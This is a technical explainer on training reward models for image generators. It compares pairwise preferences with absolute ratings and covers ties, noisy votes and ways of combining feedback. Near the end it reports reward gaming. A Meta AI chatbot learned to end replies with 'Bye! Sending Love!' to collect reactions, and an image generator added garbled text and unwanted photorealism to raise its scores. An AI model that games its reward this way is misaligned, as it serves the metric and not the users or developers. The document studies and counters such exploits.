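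The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a cat picture with a score of 4 isn't necessarily better than a lighthouse picture with a score of 2. In practice, the network's shared weights keep the constants from being arbitrary, and similar prompts probably get similar ones. But ordinary comparisons can't be used to check the constants. That would require comparisons of the same image under different prompts, which few datasets contain.

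Each prompt's constant cancels in best-of-n sampling and in GRPO, because both compare only images made for the same prompt. Filtering images from different prompts by a fixed threshold is riskier, because a rule such as "keep everything above 10" may favour images whose prompts have high constants over better images.

For the published HPSv3 benchmark, Ma and colleagues ran 11 generators on the same 12,000 prompts and averaged the scores. Each constant affects all the generators equally, so it does not change their ranking. But the constants can distort comparisons between subjects. Kolors scored 11.79 on characters and 9.87 on design, which does not establish that it draws characters better than it designs posters.

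### Pairs that come from a ranking

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues split each ranking of k images into its k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four images gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. They dropped the tied pairs and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the rest.

The loss treats the 36 pairs as independent, but they all come from one person's ranking of nine images. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to order nine images, so a ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no votes could hold up to 36 bits.

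Splitting rankings into pairs also gives more weight to prompts with more images. A prompt with nine images has 36 pairs and a prompt with four has six, so the first has six times the influence unless the team divides each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. The Plackett-Luce model avoids the split by treating a ranking as a series of choices. For nine images, it models eight choices, starting with the best of all nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on.

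### Ties

The basic model doesn't allow for ties. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 see no difference. Dropping the ties leaves 40 votes against 10 and a score gap of 1.39, as if 80% of people had preferred A. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this bias in the measured strength of preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 65 against 35 and a gap of 0.62.

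The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, handles ties explicitly. It adds a threshold θ, larger than 1, which an image's advantage has to clear before people declare it the winner:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B − ln θ)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(r_B − r_A − ln θ)

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie, which is most likely when the scores are equal. Fitting the model to the votes above gives θ = 3.7 and a score gap of 0.90, which is between the gaps from the two simpler methods.

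Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, compared this tie model with the plain one for scoring videos. They set θ to 5, so that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. The plain model often gave tied videos very different scores, while the tie model gave most of them similar scores and kept wide gaps for clear wins. Training a generator on the plain scores would have rewarded differences that people could not see.

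However, a pair should count as a tie only if someone has compared the two items. *SoliReward* (2025) describes video data in which annotators marked each clip separately as good or bad. Two clips marked bad may still differ greatly, since one may show a slightly bent finger and the other a missing head. When the researchers added 150,000 such pairs as ties, the scorer became less accurate, and people looked worse in videos from a generator trained with it.

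A tie can also hide a trade-off. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had annotators rate edited images on how well they followed the instruction and how good they looked. If two images tied overall but each won on one criterion, the pair was entered twice with opposite winners. Under the plain loss, the opposite labels pull the gap between the two scores towards zero, just as half a vote for each image would. The paper reports smoother training with this method, but the network can't learn from these labels alone which image won on which criterion.

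### Careless votes and HPSv3's loss

Careless votes shrink the measured gaps between images, and they shrink the largest gaps most. If a fifth of voters click at random, an image that 95% of careful people would choose gets 86% of the votes, and its measured lead drops from 2.94 to 1.82. A 60% preference drops only to 58%.

If the dataset records who cast each vote, a team can estimate how reliable each rater is. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates item quality and rater reliability together, so votes from erratic raters count for less. Two of its authors worked for a company that sells rankings of this kind.

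HPSv3 deals with inconsistent labels inside the loss. For each image, the network produces a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the score becomes a normal distribution instead of a single number. Ma and colleagues took the method from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who introduced it for language models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. The chance that the first image wins is the ordinary sigmoid averaged over all the scores the two images might have:

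P(x₁ beats x₂) = ∬ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂)·N(r₁ | μ₁, σ₁)·N(r₂ | μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so this reduces to the average of sigmoid(z), where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). That average has no simple formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by drawing random values of z in a way that lets the gradient reach μ and σ. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner.

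If two images have mean scores that differ by 3 and neither score has any spread, the higher-scoring image has a 95% chance of being preferred. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 82%. This spread cuts the training loss from 3.05 to 1.69 when the lower-scoring image is preferred, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.20 when the higher-scoring one is. Training therefore widens the score distributions where the network's predictions are often wrong and narrows them where they are usually right.

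Sun and colleagues tested this by reversing a share of the labels in text data. The model's uncertainty, measured by the overlap between score distributions, rose as the reversed share approached one half, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. This kind of uncertainty can therefore flag labels that contradict each other, but not a mistake that most annotators make. A single pair also isn't enough to separate the spread from the gap, because a gap of 1.49 with no spread gives the same 82%, so the network has to learn the spread, σ, from patterns across many pairs.

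Ma and colleagues compared the two losses on the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The figures are preference accuracy on four test sets.

| Test set | Plain loss | Uncertainty-aware loss | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% | 0.7 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% | 0.1 |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% | 0.6 |

All four results improved, but three did so by less than 1 point, and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs. The largest gain was on choices by individual app users, where inconsistent labels are presumably most common. Network size mattered far more. With the new loss, a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only 66.3% on HPDv3, against 76.9% for the larger model.

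### Circular preferences and divided groups

People may prefer image A to image B for its colours, B to C for its anatomy and C to A for its match to the prompt. No single score can represent this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that this also holds for models that score several qualities and then add up the scores. Models that take both images as input and predict the winner can represent cycles, but some of them need a separate calculation for every pair.

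Circles seem to be uncommon for images. Zhu and colleagues looked for circular majorities among four images judged by five people. If everyone ranked at random, 21.1% of prompts would contain one. In the HPDv2 test data, restricted to its four strongest generators, the figure was 6.0%. For the designers, it ranged from 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. Some of these circles must be due to chance, because the panels were small. A single score therefore probably loses little by ignoring circles, and less for general pictures than for graphic design.

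Disagreement between groups is harder to detect. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a painted look and 40% always prefer a photographic one. The votes split 60 to 40, which gives the same score gap of 0.41 as a population in which each person chooses the painted look 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise votes alone cannot identify such hidden groups, and that finding them requires rankings of three or more options.

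The low rate of circles does not rule out opposing factions among Zhu and colleagues' designers, although they did have full rankings and argue that it does. If three of the five designers had shared one taste and the other two the opposite taste, the three would always have formed the majority, and no circles would have appeared.

When the groups are known in advance, a team can train a scorer for each. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) does this for three organisations of disabled people in Kenya and the United States, each of which chose a representative to judge the images. The researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 5 for each image instead of pairwise comparisons, because the representatives found it difficult to choose between two images that misrepresented their community in different ways.

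## Training on absolute ratings, and how that compares with training on pairs

When annotators rate images, each image comes with a number that the network can learn to predict directly. If y is the rating and r(x, c) is the predicted score, the simplest loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(x, c) − y)²

The slope of the squared error with respect to the score is 2·(r − y), so the correction shrinks as the score approaches the rating and stops when the two are equal. If three annotators rate a lighthouse picture 3, 4 and 5, the loss is lowest at their average, 4. The Bradley-Terry loss for a single vote has no such stopping point. Ratings also determine the constant that could be added to every score for a prompt without affecting comparisons, provided annotators use the scale in the same way for different prompts.

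### Scores from a vision-language model

A vision-language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible token before it writes one. A developer can ask it for a mark from 1 to 5, read the five probabilities and use their expected value as the score:

r(x, c) = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose the model gives a picture a 5% chance of being rated 2, 15% of 3, 50% of 4 and 30% of 5. The score is 0.10 + 0.45 + 2.00 + 1.50 = 4.05. If the annotator rated it 3, the squared error is 1.05² ≈ 1.10, and training shifts probability from the high ratings to the lower ones.

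Using only the mark the model writes discards information. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the example of two images with expected scores of 3.8 and 4.2, which may both get a written mark of 4. When they trained scorers by reinforcement learning, computing the reward from the expected score gave higher preference accuracy than using the written mark.

The squared error depends only on the expected score, so it can't distinguish a model that puts all its probability on 3 from one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The alternative is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), which depends on the probability the model assigns to the annotator's mark. In the example above it is −ln 0.15 = 1.90. Averaged over many ratings, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of annotators who gave each mark, so the model can learn that annotators disagree about an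 image.

### Qwen's experiment with two reward models

In work published in June 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues compared the two formats while developing the generator Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. They fine-tuned two scorers with the same vision-language architecture, one on ratings with a squared-error loss and the other on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained the generator against each scorer.

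For the ratings, the team sampled prompts from high-quality portrait images and rewrote them to vary the language. Annotators gave each image two scores from 1 to 5, one for quality (clarity, lighting, colour, style and material texture) and one for fidelity (structure, physical consistency and the absence of AI artifacts). For the pairs, annotators compared two images of the same prompt on match to the text, structural distortion, texture and aesthetic appeal, in that order of priority. Both datasets drew on the same pool of generators.

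The team found that the scorer trained on ratings led to images with finer texture and fewer artifacts, and it adopted ratings for all its vision-language reward models. It attributes the difference to ratings recording how good an image is on a calibrated scale, while comparisons record only which image is better.

The published evidence is limited to pictures for three prompts (an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic), with no win rate or accuracy figure for either scorer. The finished generator ranked higher on public leaderboards than it did before reinforcement learning, but this does not show whether it is better than a generator trained on the pair-based score.

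The datasets differed in their instructions as well as their format. The rating instructions listed unnatural smoothing and repeated texture as faults, and the team then judged the results largely on texture and artifacts. The pair instructions gave priority to how well the image matched the prompt. Xu, Gao and colleagues argue that images from strong generators usually match their prompts and have no structural faults, so most comparisons depend on texture and appeal anyway. That reduces the difference, but a pair in which one image misses a detail of the prompt still produces a label unrelated to texture. The prompts may differ too, since the team describes the portrait-based sampling only for the ratings.

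The explanation is also incomplete, because the generator learns nothing from the absolute level that ratings supply. GRPO cancels it, just as it cancels the per-prompt constant. If ratings did help, it was probably because they gave more accurate score differences between images of the same prompt, or taught the network more about which faults matter.

### Both formats from the same annotators

Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of the scorers, using video. Their annotators compared pairs of clips on visual quality, motion and match to the text, and also rated each clip from 1 to 5. The researchers trained one version of a 2-billion-parameter model on the pairs and another on the ratings, using increasing amounts of data. The pair-trained version predicted held-out choices more accurately at every amount. On a benchmark of recent generators, the largest gap was for motion, where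 the pair-trained scorer reached 73.5% accuracy and the rating-trained one 65.6%. The two were almost equally accurate on an older benchmark.

Liu and colleagues point out that annotators can often see a difference between two clips that they gave the same mark. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) measured this for language models' answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. In 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer.

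| Work | Material | Trained on ratings | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Video, recent generators | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Video, mostly older generators | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Edited images | 49.6% | 64.0% |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Text | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The figures measure preference accuracy, which favours scorers trained on pairs because the test has the same form as their training. The very large gap in the third row may also be partly due to uncertainty modelling, which Wu and colleagues included in their pairwise loss but not in their plain regression on ratings.

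The text results slightly favour ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues raised the pair-trained figure to 92.7% by weighting each comparison by how strongly the annotators preferred the winner. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same prompts and answers to train scorers from a range of language models. It found a large advantage for ratings, but a much smaller one for the stronger models. Part of the advantage may come from the rating dataset keeping answers that annotators could not tell apart, which the pair dataset left out. Training the rating-trained scorer further on weighted pairs gave 93.7%, better than either format alone.

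None of these tests involved training a generator on each of the two scorers and asking people which images they preferred. Qwen did train a generator in its experiment, but did not use matched labels or report a vote on the images.

### Z-Reward's refined ratings

Jin and colleagues changed how annotators rate images. Annotators score each image on four qualities: match to the text, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The guidelines describe five levels for each quality and illustrate every level with 15 to 20 example images. Annotators then compare all the images for the same prompt that received the same level, and move those they can tell apart up or down by half a point. Two portraits that both started at 4 might end at 4 and 4.5. Reviewers check the results, and only annotators above a set accuracy contribute to the training data.

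This gives the annotator information that the scorer won't have. The example images alone would take up about 307,000 tokens of a model's input, and a scorer that sees one image at a time can't look at the others made for the prompt. The team therefore trained the model on both the marks and the gaps between them. For two images with human marks s_w and s_l and expected scores μ_w and μ_l, the gap loss is proportional to

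|(μ_w − μ_l) − (s_w − s_l)|

Suppose people rate two images 4.0 and 3.5, and the model predicts 4.4 and 3.2. The predicted gap is 1.2 instead of 0.5, so a loss that matches the predicted gap to the human one pulls the scores together. The Bradley-Terry loss would push them further apart, because a gap of 1.2 gives the winner only a 77% chance of being preferred. *CropReward* (2026) offers some independent support from image cropping. Its scorer learned to match differences between scores derived from people's comparisons, and on nine of ten measures it did better than versions trained on the individual scores or on the order alone.

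Z-Reward uses two models. A 27-billion-parameter teacher writes out its reasoning before it assigns probabilities to the marks. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to reproduce those probabilities without the reasoning. The student therefore needs one output token per score, compared with about 750 for a model of the same size that reasons first.

On the team's own test set, the teacher ordered 89.6% of pairs the way people had, and the student 88.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the marks gave 81.4% for the larger model and 74.6% for the smaller. The student was right on 98.0% of pairs whose human marks differed by more than half a point, so its errors are mostly on pairs with closer marks.

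These percentages aren't comparable with HPSv3's 76.9% on HPDv3. The "human choice" in each pair comes from the annotators' average ratings, after dropping the highest and lowest, and pairs with equal ratings are left out. The test also uses the same guidelines as the training data. The results show that Jin and colleagues' method improves on simpler training on ratings, but they don't show whether it improves on training on pairs, because the study did not train a Bradley-Terry scorer on these images.

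They also tested the scorer by using it to train a generator. For 400 prompts, professional annotators compared images from before and after training without knowing which was which. The share of prompts on which the new image won was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which it lost. A score built on ratings can therefore produce a large gain that people notice, although a pair-based score might have done so too.

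### The Thinking Reward Model

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, also train on single images first and use pairs afterwards. Their 9-billion-parameter Thinking Reward Model writes a checklist for each case, answers every item yes or no, and gives the image a score from 0 to 10. For a poster, the items might cover the wording, the layout and the sharpness of the letters. The model learned this procedure from about 48,000 examples of image generation and editing. A teacher model drafted the checklists and scores, and experts reviewed and calibrated them, so the scores are not purely human ratings.

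The researchers then used about 4,000 pairs to teach the model finer distinctions. At first, they rewarded it according to the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct order. A wider gap between the two scores always earned more reward, so preferred images drifted towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom.

Their replacement gives no extra reward for widening the gap between the two images' scores beyond a set margin, m. The model scores each image eight times without seeing the other one. A score for the preferred image earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected image's average by more than m, and 0 otherwise. A score for the rejected image earns 1 only if it falls below the preferred image's average by more than m. Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and m is 0.05 for image generation. If the rejected image averages 0.60, scores of 0.66 and 0.95 for the preferred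 image both earn a reward of 1.

Training on the pairs raised accuracy on two image-generation benchmarks, from 70.1% to 71.2% on GenAI-T2I and from 65.8% to 67.9% on MMRB2-T2I. Those figures exclude ties, where the model gave both images the same score. Ties made up 12.2% of pairs on the first benchmark and 20.7% on the second, and counting each as half right lowers the final results to 68.4% and 63.9%. The paper reports 70.8% and 60.2% for HPSv3, which was trained on pairs. HPSv3's scores are continuous and should rarely tie, so with ties counted it is probably still ahead on the first benchmark and behind on the second.

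Ties also matter in training, because a generator can't learn to favour one of two images that have the same score. Generators trained on the Thinking Reward Model's scores still improved on all the text-to-image benchmarks the team used. FLUX.1-dev, for example, rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the requested objects. Those benchmarks mainly measure how well an image follows its prompt, not whether people like it.

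Bai and colleagues give two reasons for scoring images one at a time. The first is that it takes fewer evaluations. A group of G images needs G scores, but comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. For the groups of 24 that they used with FLUX.1-dev, that is 24 evaluations against 276, or 552 if each pair is shown in both orders. Comparing only some of the pairs reduces the number, but an image's reward then depends on which images it was compared with.

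The second reason is that a model's choice can depend on the order of the images. When the two images were swapped, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice in 54.7% of pairs, slightly more often than random guessing would. A 72-billion-parameter model did so in 25.5%. None of these models had been fine-tuned as a reward model, so a model trained for the task may well be more consistent.

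Both arguments apply to models that take two images as input, not to pairwise labels. HPSv3 and most other Bradley-Terry scorers learn from pairs but score each image alone, and Su and colleagues note that such scores can also be used for thresholds and filtering. Taking both images as input does have benefits. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving scenes, a model given two vehicle images together predicted 95% of preferences, against 91% for one that scored them separately using the same image features. Pref-GRPO, a training method, compares the generator's images with one another to avoid magnifying tiny gaps between separate scores, although this takes more computation.

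### When to use ratings and when to use pairs

Ratings work best when annotators can apply a clear standard. In *SoliReward*, five annotators labelled videos both singly and in pairs. They agreed 77.3% of the time on whether a single clip passed or failed on a specific quality, but only 54.7% on comparisons. Agreement corrected for chance was also higher for the single-clip labels, at 0.49 against 0.35. The aesthetic study described earlier found the opposite, with better agreement in comparisons than in marks from 1 to 5. The difference makes sense, since whether a hand is deformed is closer to a matter of fact than whether a picture deserves a 3 or a 4 for beauty.

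Pass-or-fail labels can also make scores comparable across prompts, which ordinary comparisons do not. *SoliReward* did this by training on pairs that matched a passing clip with a failing clip from another prompt. Absolute ratings and pass-or-fail labels are therefore better for rejecting faulty images or filtering a mixed collection by a single threshold. Finer rating scales take more preparation. Z-Reward's guidelines needed at least 300 example images before the ratings were consistent enough to use.

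Comparisons are better for matters of taste and for images of similar quality, many of which get the same mark on a five-point scale. Strong generators and generators late in training produce many such images. Comparisons also suit a team with no time to calibrate its annotators, because a strict annotator and a generous one can still choose the same image. If a team can collect both, the results from Z-Reward, the Thinking Reward Model and the text experiments support starting with ratings and adding comparisons to separate images with similar ratings.

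## Combining the three kinds of feedback

A remix, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a win over another image have no common unit, so a team that wants to learn from all three has to choose how to combine them. It can convert every label to the same format before training, train one scorer on labels in different formats, or train separate scorers and add up their outputs.

### Converting everything to pairs

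The simplest method turns every label into a comparison. If an annotator gives one lighthouse picture a 5 and another a 3, the first becomes the winner of a pair. The team can then train on all the pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Picsart's researchers did this with remixes by pairing popular images with unremixed ones, and the HPDv3 dataset combines paid annotators' comparisons with Midjourney users' picks.

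Converting ratings into pairwise comparisons discards their absolute level and the size of the difference between them. A 5 against a 1 produces the same label as a 4 against a 3, and two equal ratings produce no winner. When the two ratings come from different annotators, the wrong image can win because some annotators are stricter than others.

### One hidden score behind every label

A joint model keeps each label in its own format. It assumes that every image has one hidden quality score, r, and that comparisons, ratings and user signals are all noisy measurements of it. The network learns r by minimising a weighted sum:

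loss = λ_C·C + λ_R·R + λ_U·U

- C is the average Bradley-Terry loss over the comparisons.
- R is the average of −log P(y | r) over the ratings, where y is the mark.
- U is the average of −log P(u | r) over the user signals, where u is 1 if the user left a signal and 0 otherwise.

For the ratings, the model needs a link between the score and the marks. A common choice gives each mark k a threshold t_k:

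P(mark of at least k) = sigmoid(r − t_k)

An image whose score equals t_4 gets at least a 4 from half the raters. The chance of exactly 4 is the chance of at least 4 minus the chance of a 5.

The weights λ set how much each source counts. If the weights are proportional to the number of labels, every label counts equally and the largest source dominates. Picsart's 3 million pairs outnumber the roughly 54,000 overall ratings in RichHF-18K by about 55 to 1. A team can raise λ_R to give the ratings more influence, but it needs held-out human judgements to choose the value.

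Suppose people prefer image A to image B in 8 of 10 comparisons, half of the raters give A at least a 4, and nobody has rated B. The team sets t_4 at 1.0, which fixes the constant that comparisons leave open. A's score must then be 1.0. The comparisons put B lower by ln 4 = 1.39, at −0.39. The share of raters who should give B at least a 4 is

sigmoid(−0.39 − 1.0) = sigmoid(−1.39) = 20%

So the model predicts ratings for an image that nobody has rated. The prediction assumes that ratings and comparisons have the same noise scale, so that a one-point difference in quality is equally easy to notice in both. If ratings are noisier, the link becomes sigmoid((r − t_k)/s), with s above 1. With s = 2, the predicted share for B rises from 20% to 33%.

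A wrong noise scale also distorts the scores. If 33% of raters actually give B at least a 4 and the model assumes ratings and comparisons are equally noisy, the ratings imply a gap of 0.69 between the images, while the comparisons imply 1.39. The fitted gap falls between the two and matches neither set of labels. A team can estimate s from images that have both kinds of label, which here gives 1.39 / 0.69 ≈ 2.

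*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general theory for linking different kinds of feedback to one score. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In the theory's simplest form, the chance of choosing option c is proportional to e^(β·r(c)), where β measures how reliably people choose the better option. With two images and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Saving a picture is a choice between saving it and moving on. A mark of at least 4 also fits if we imagine the rater comparing the image with one that only just deserves a 4. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, which plays the role of 1/s. But the team has to know what the options were. For example, a user who never scrolled down to a picture didn't choose to leave it unsaved.

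*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) models ratings and comparisons jointly. A difference of 1 on its scale means that 75% of people choose the better image. The model assumes normally distributed errors, so the chance of choosing the better image is Φ(gap / 1.48), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An 8-to-2 preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.25. The model also allows for each rater's personal bias and assumes a straight-line relation between ratings and the scores from comparisons. An earlier model by Ye and Doermann used cutoffs between rating categories, much like t_4 above, but according to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, its combined scale could not be read as probabilities.

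Their data cast doubt on the assumption that ratings and comparisons are equally noisy. The noise varied with the task and dataset, but people generally confused images more often when rating them than when comparing them. In simulations with equal labour time, comparisons also gave more accurate scores on average. However, when people compare only versions of the same photograph, each photograph gets its own scale, and ratings can connect these scales without extra comparisons between different photographs. The same problem arises with image generators when people compare only images made from the same prompt, since this leaves an unknown constant in each prompt's scores.

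The evidence comes mostly from ordinary photographs and video frames that researchers had damaged with compression, blur or noise. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say their unit measures impairment, not aesthetics, so the straight-line relation may not hold for generated pictures that differ mainly in beauty. In *AIC-3 Contribution from Cloudinary*, Sneyers, Ben Baruch and Vaxman also combined comparisons with absolute opinions, but their set of 22,153 annotated images was also for image compression.

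The joint model's biggest assumption is that all the labels measure the same quality. PickScore's near-zero correlation with plausibility ratings suggests that users' choices and annotators' ratings can measure quite different things. When they do, a single score averages them, and better noise estimates won't fix that.

### When users like an image and do nothing

User signals need a further correction, because many people who like an image neither save nor share it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose one for language models. Let p be the chance that a user likes a response, and a the chance that a user who likes it acts on that, for example by copying it. Then

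P(signal) = p·a

P(liked, given no signal) = p·(1 − a) / (1 − p·a)

Suppose 70% of users are likely to like a response, but only 10% of those would copy it. If a user doesn't copy it, the chance that they liked it falls only from 70% to 68%. If 90% of those who like it would copy it, the chance falls to 19%. In the first case, ImplicitRM counts the uncopied response as 68% liked and 32% disliked, whereas a simpler method would count it as entirely disliked. ImplicitRM trains two small networks, one to estimate the chance that a user likes a response and the other to estimate the chance that a user who likes it will copy it. Each training round uses the previous round's estimates to decide how much of each uncopied response to count as liked.

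The ImplicitRM experiments used only text, and they simulated users' silence by hiding some of the positive labels in three explicitly labelled datasets. Compared with treating silence as dislike, the method raised R², the share of variation in the true labels that the scorer explains, from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods reached 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. The correction helped most when few satisfied users left a signal.

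Real logs are harder to learn from because they show only the product p·a. If 10% of viewers like a picture and all of them save it, the log looks the same as if everyone likes it and 10% save it. ImplicitRM has to separate p from a using patterns across many responses, and the proof that it is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who liked what are already correct. An image app could get outside evidence by asking a random sample of users whether they liked a picture they had just seen. ImplicitRM also treats every signal as approval, so it doesn't handle accidental taps or people who share a picture to mock it.

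### Shared networks and training in stages

When the sources measure different qualities, a team can train one network with several outputs, or heads. The network turns the prompt and image into a list of features, and each head combines the features into its own score, such as expected popularity or anatomical accuracy. Because the heads share these features, labels from one source can improve another head's score. For example, if training on ratings helps the network recognise malformed hands, the head trained on comparisons can use that feature too. The heads can use different scales, but the team still has to decide which head to optimise or how to weight them.

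Another option is to train on plentiful noisy data first and then on a smaller set of careful labels. The first stage covers many subjects and styles, and the second corrects the scorer's judgement. Training in stages worked well in the text experiment where a scorer learned from ratings and then from weighted comparisons, although those ratings were also careful labels. A small final dataset may correct the scorer only on the subjects it contains. If nearly all the careful labels are for portraits, the scorer may keep its old errors on posters.

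### Adding separate rewards

Separate scorers are easier to inspect and adjust. If the text in images gets worse, a team can retrain or reweight the text scorer and leave the others alone. *YaART* (Kastryulin, Konev and colleagues, 2024) describes an early production system of this kind at the technology company Yandex. Annotators rated 66,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 3 to help select training data, and the team used human preferences to train one scorer for aesthetics and another for visual defects. During reinforcement learning, the team added a third scorer for how well the image matched the prompt and chose weights that put all three on a similar scale. The generator won a growing share of comparisons against its starting version during training, but the team did not test each reward separately.

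The clearest experiment on how much weight to give user feedback comes from a text chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one scorer on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people left on Meta AI's replies, a second on annotators' comparisons of helpfulness, and a third on safety judgements. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight for Love to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

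In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The helpfulness score fell further at the higher weight, and safety fell by a similar amount at both weights. Under strong optimisation, the chatbot also learned to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Missing feedback probably contributed to that. Only about 0.1% of replies received a Love reaction, and the scorer treated all the others as negative examples. Users often gave the reaction when ending a conversation, so a goodbye raised the chance of a reaction without making the reply more useful. In the notation above, the chatbot could earn reward by raising *a* instead of *p*. Similarly, an image generator rewarded for shares could learn to favour pictures that suit a birthday message, even if they are no better than other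 pictures.

The Love scorer did predict Love reactions, as it was trained to. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of these reactions. Han and colleagues still recommend using it only alongside other checks, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

### Arena's votes, checklists and vetoes

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues described a composed reward for images in much more detail. For its human feedback, they used Arena users' votes from April 2025 to June 2026, after removing careless voters and low-quality prompts. They trained a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 5 million votes to produce a Bradley-Terry score. During training, they slightly changed the images' colours and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on such details.

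Automatic checklists replace manual labels. For 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote 182,230 questions about whether the requested content was present, an average of 18 per prompt. A vision-language model answered them for every generated image, and the share of "yes" answers became the faithfulness reward. Some questions depend on others, so if a picture of a mandala contains no skulls, a question about whether the skulls are tiny automatically gets a "no".

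Rewarding faithfulness alone can produce cluttered images, because an extra object may make a requested idea easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a generator trained on votes and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse. The team therefore wrote another 26,213 questions about unwanted additions. It applied the resulting constraint reward only to prompts that a classifier labelled strict, about 31% of the total. In a check of 400 prompts, the classifier agreed with two of the researchers on 89.5%.

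The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits. It added unrequested, garbled text and turned illustrations into photorealistic pictures. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses only one image, while the style detector compares the image with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because too much realism is hard to recognise without a reference.

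The detectors work as vetoes. With each score expressed in standard deviations from the batch average, the total reward is

R = z_pref − v·max(z_pref, 0) + z_faith + g·z_constr

Here v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit that matters for the prompt, and g is 1 if the prompt is strict. Suppose an image scores 1.5 on preference, 0.4 on faithfulness and −0.2 on constraints for a strict prompt. Its reward is 1.7, but if a detector flags garbled text, the veto removes the preference score and leaves 0.2. An image with no detected exploit gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

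The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained FLUX.2-dev won against the original, as judged by a vision-language model on 1,000 prompts.

| Reward | With Arena's scorer | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Constraints added for all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraints added for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
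| Strict-only constraints, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Strict-only constraints, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the strict-only runs with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Faithfulness without any preference score reached only 36.6%, so the votes and the checklists both contributed. The largest differences in the table come from adding faithfulness to preference and from using the detectors as vetoes instead of as a reward, although the vetoes themselves did not raise the win rate.

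The vetoes showed a benefit only when the team averaged the weight changes from the runs with and without them. The generator trained without vetoes clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the one trained with vetoes on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging two saved versions of the veto run gave 64.4% with Arena's scorer and 56.1% with PickScore, so combining different rewards probably helped more than averaging alone.

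Training the preference scorer on more votes also raised the win rate, though with diminishing returns. The strict-only recipe without vetoes had a win rate of 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million.

The researchers chose the best of five saved versions using the same 1,000 prompts as for these results, which inflates every run's results somewhat. On 791 outside prompts, the averaged generator won 60.1%, compared with 56.3% for the strict-only recipe and 55.6% for preference and faithfulness alone. The full system's advantage holds on new prompts, but the constraint reward by itself adds little there. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the faithfulness questions for errors.

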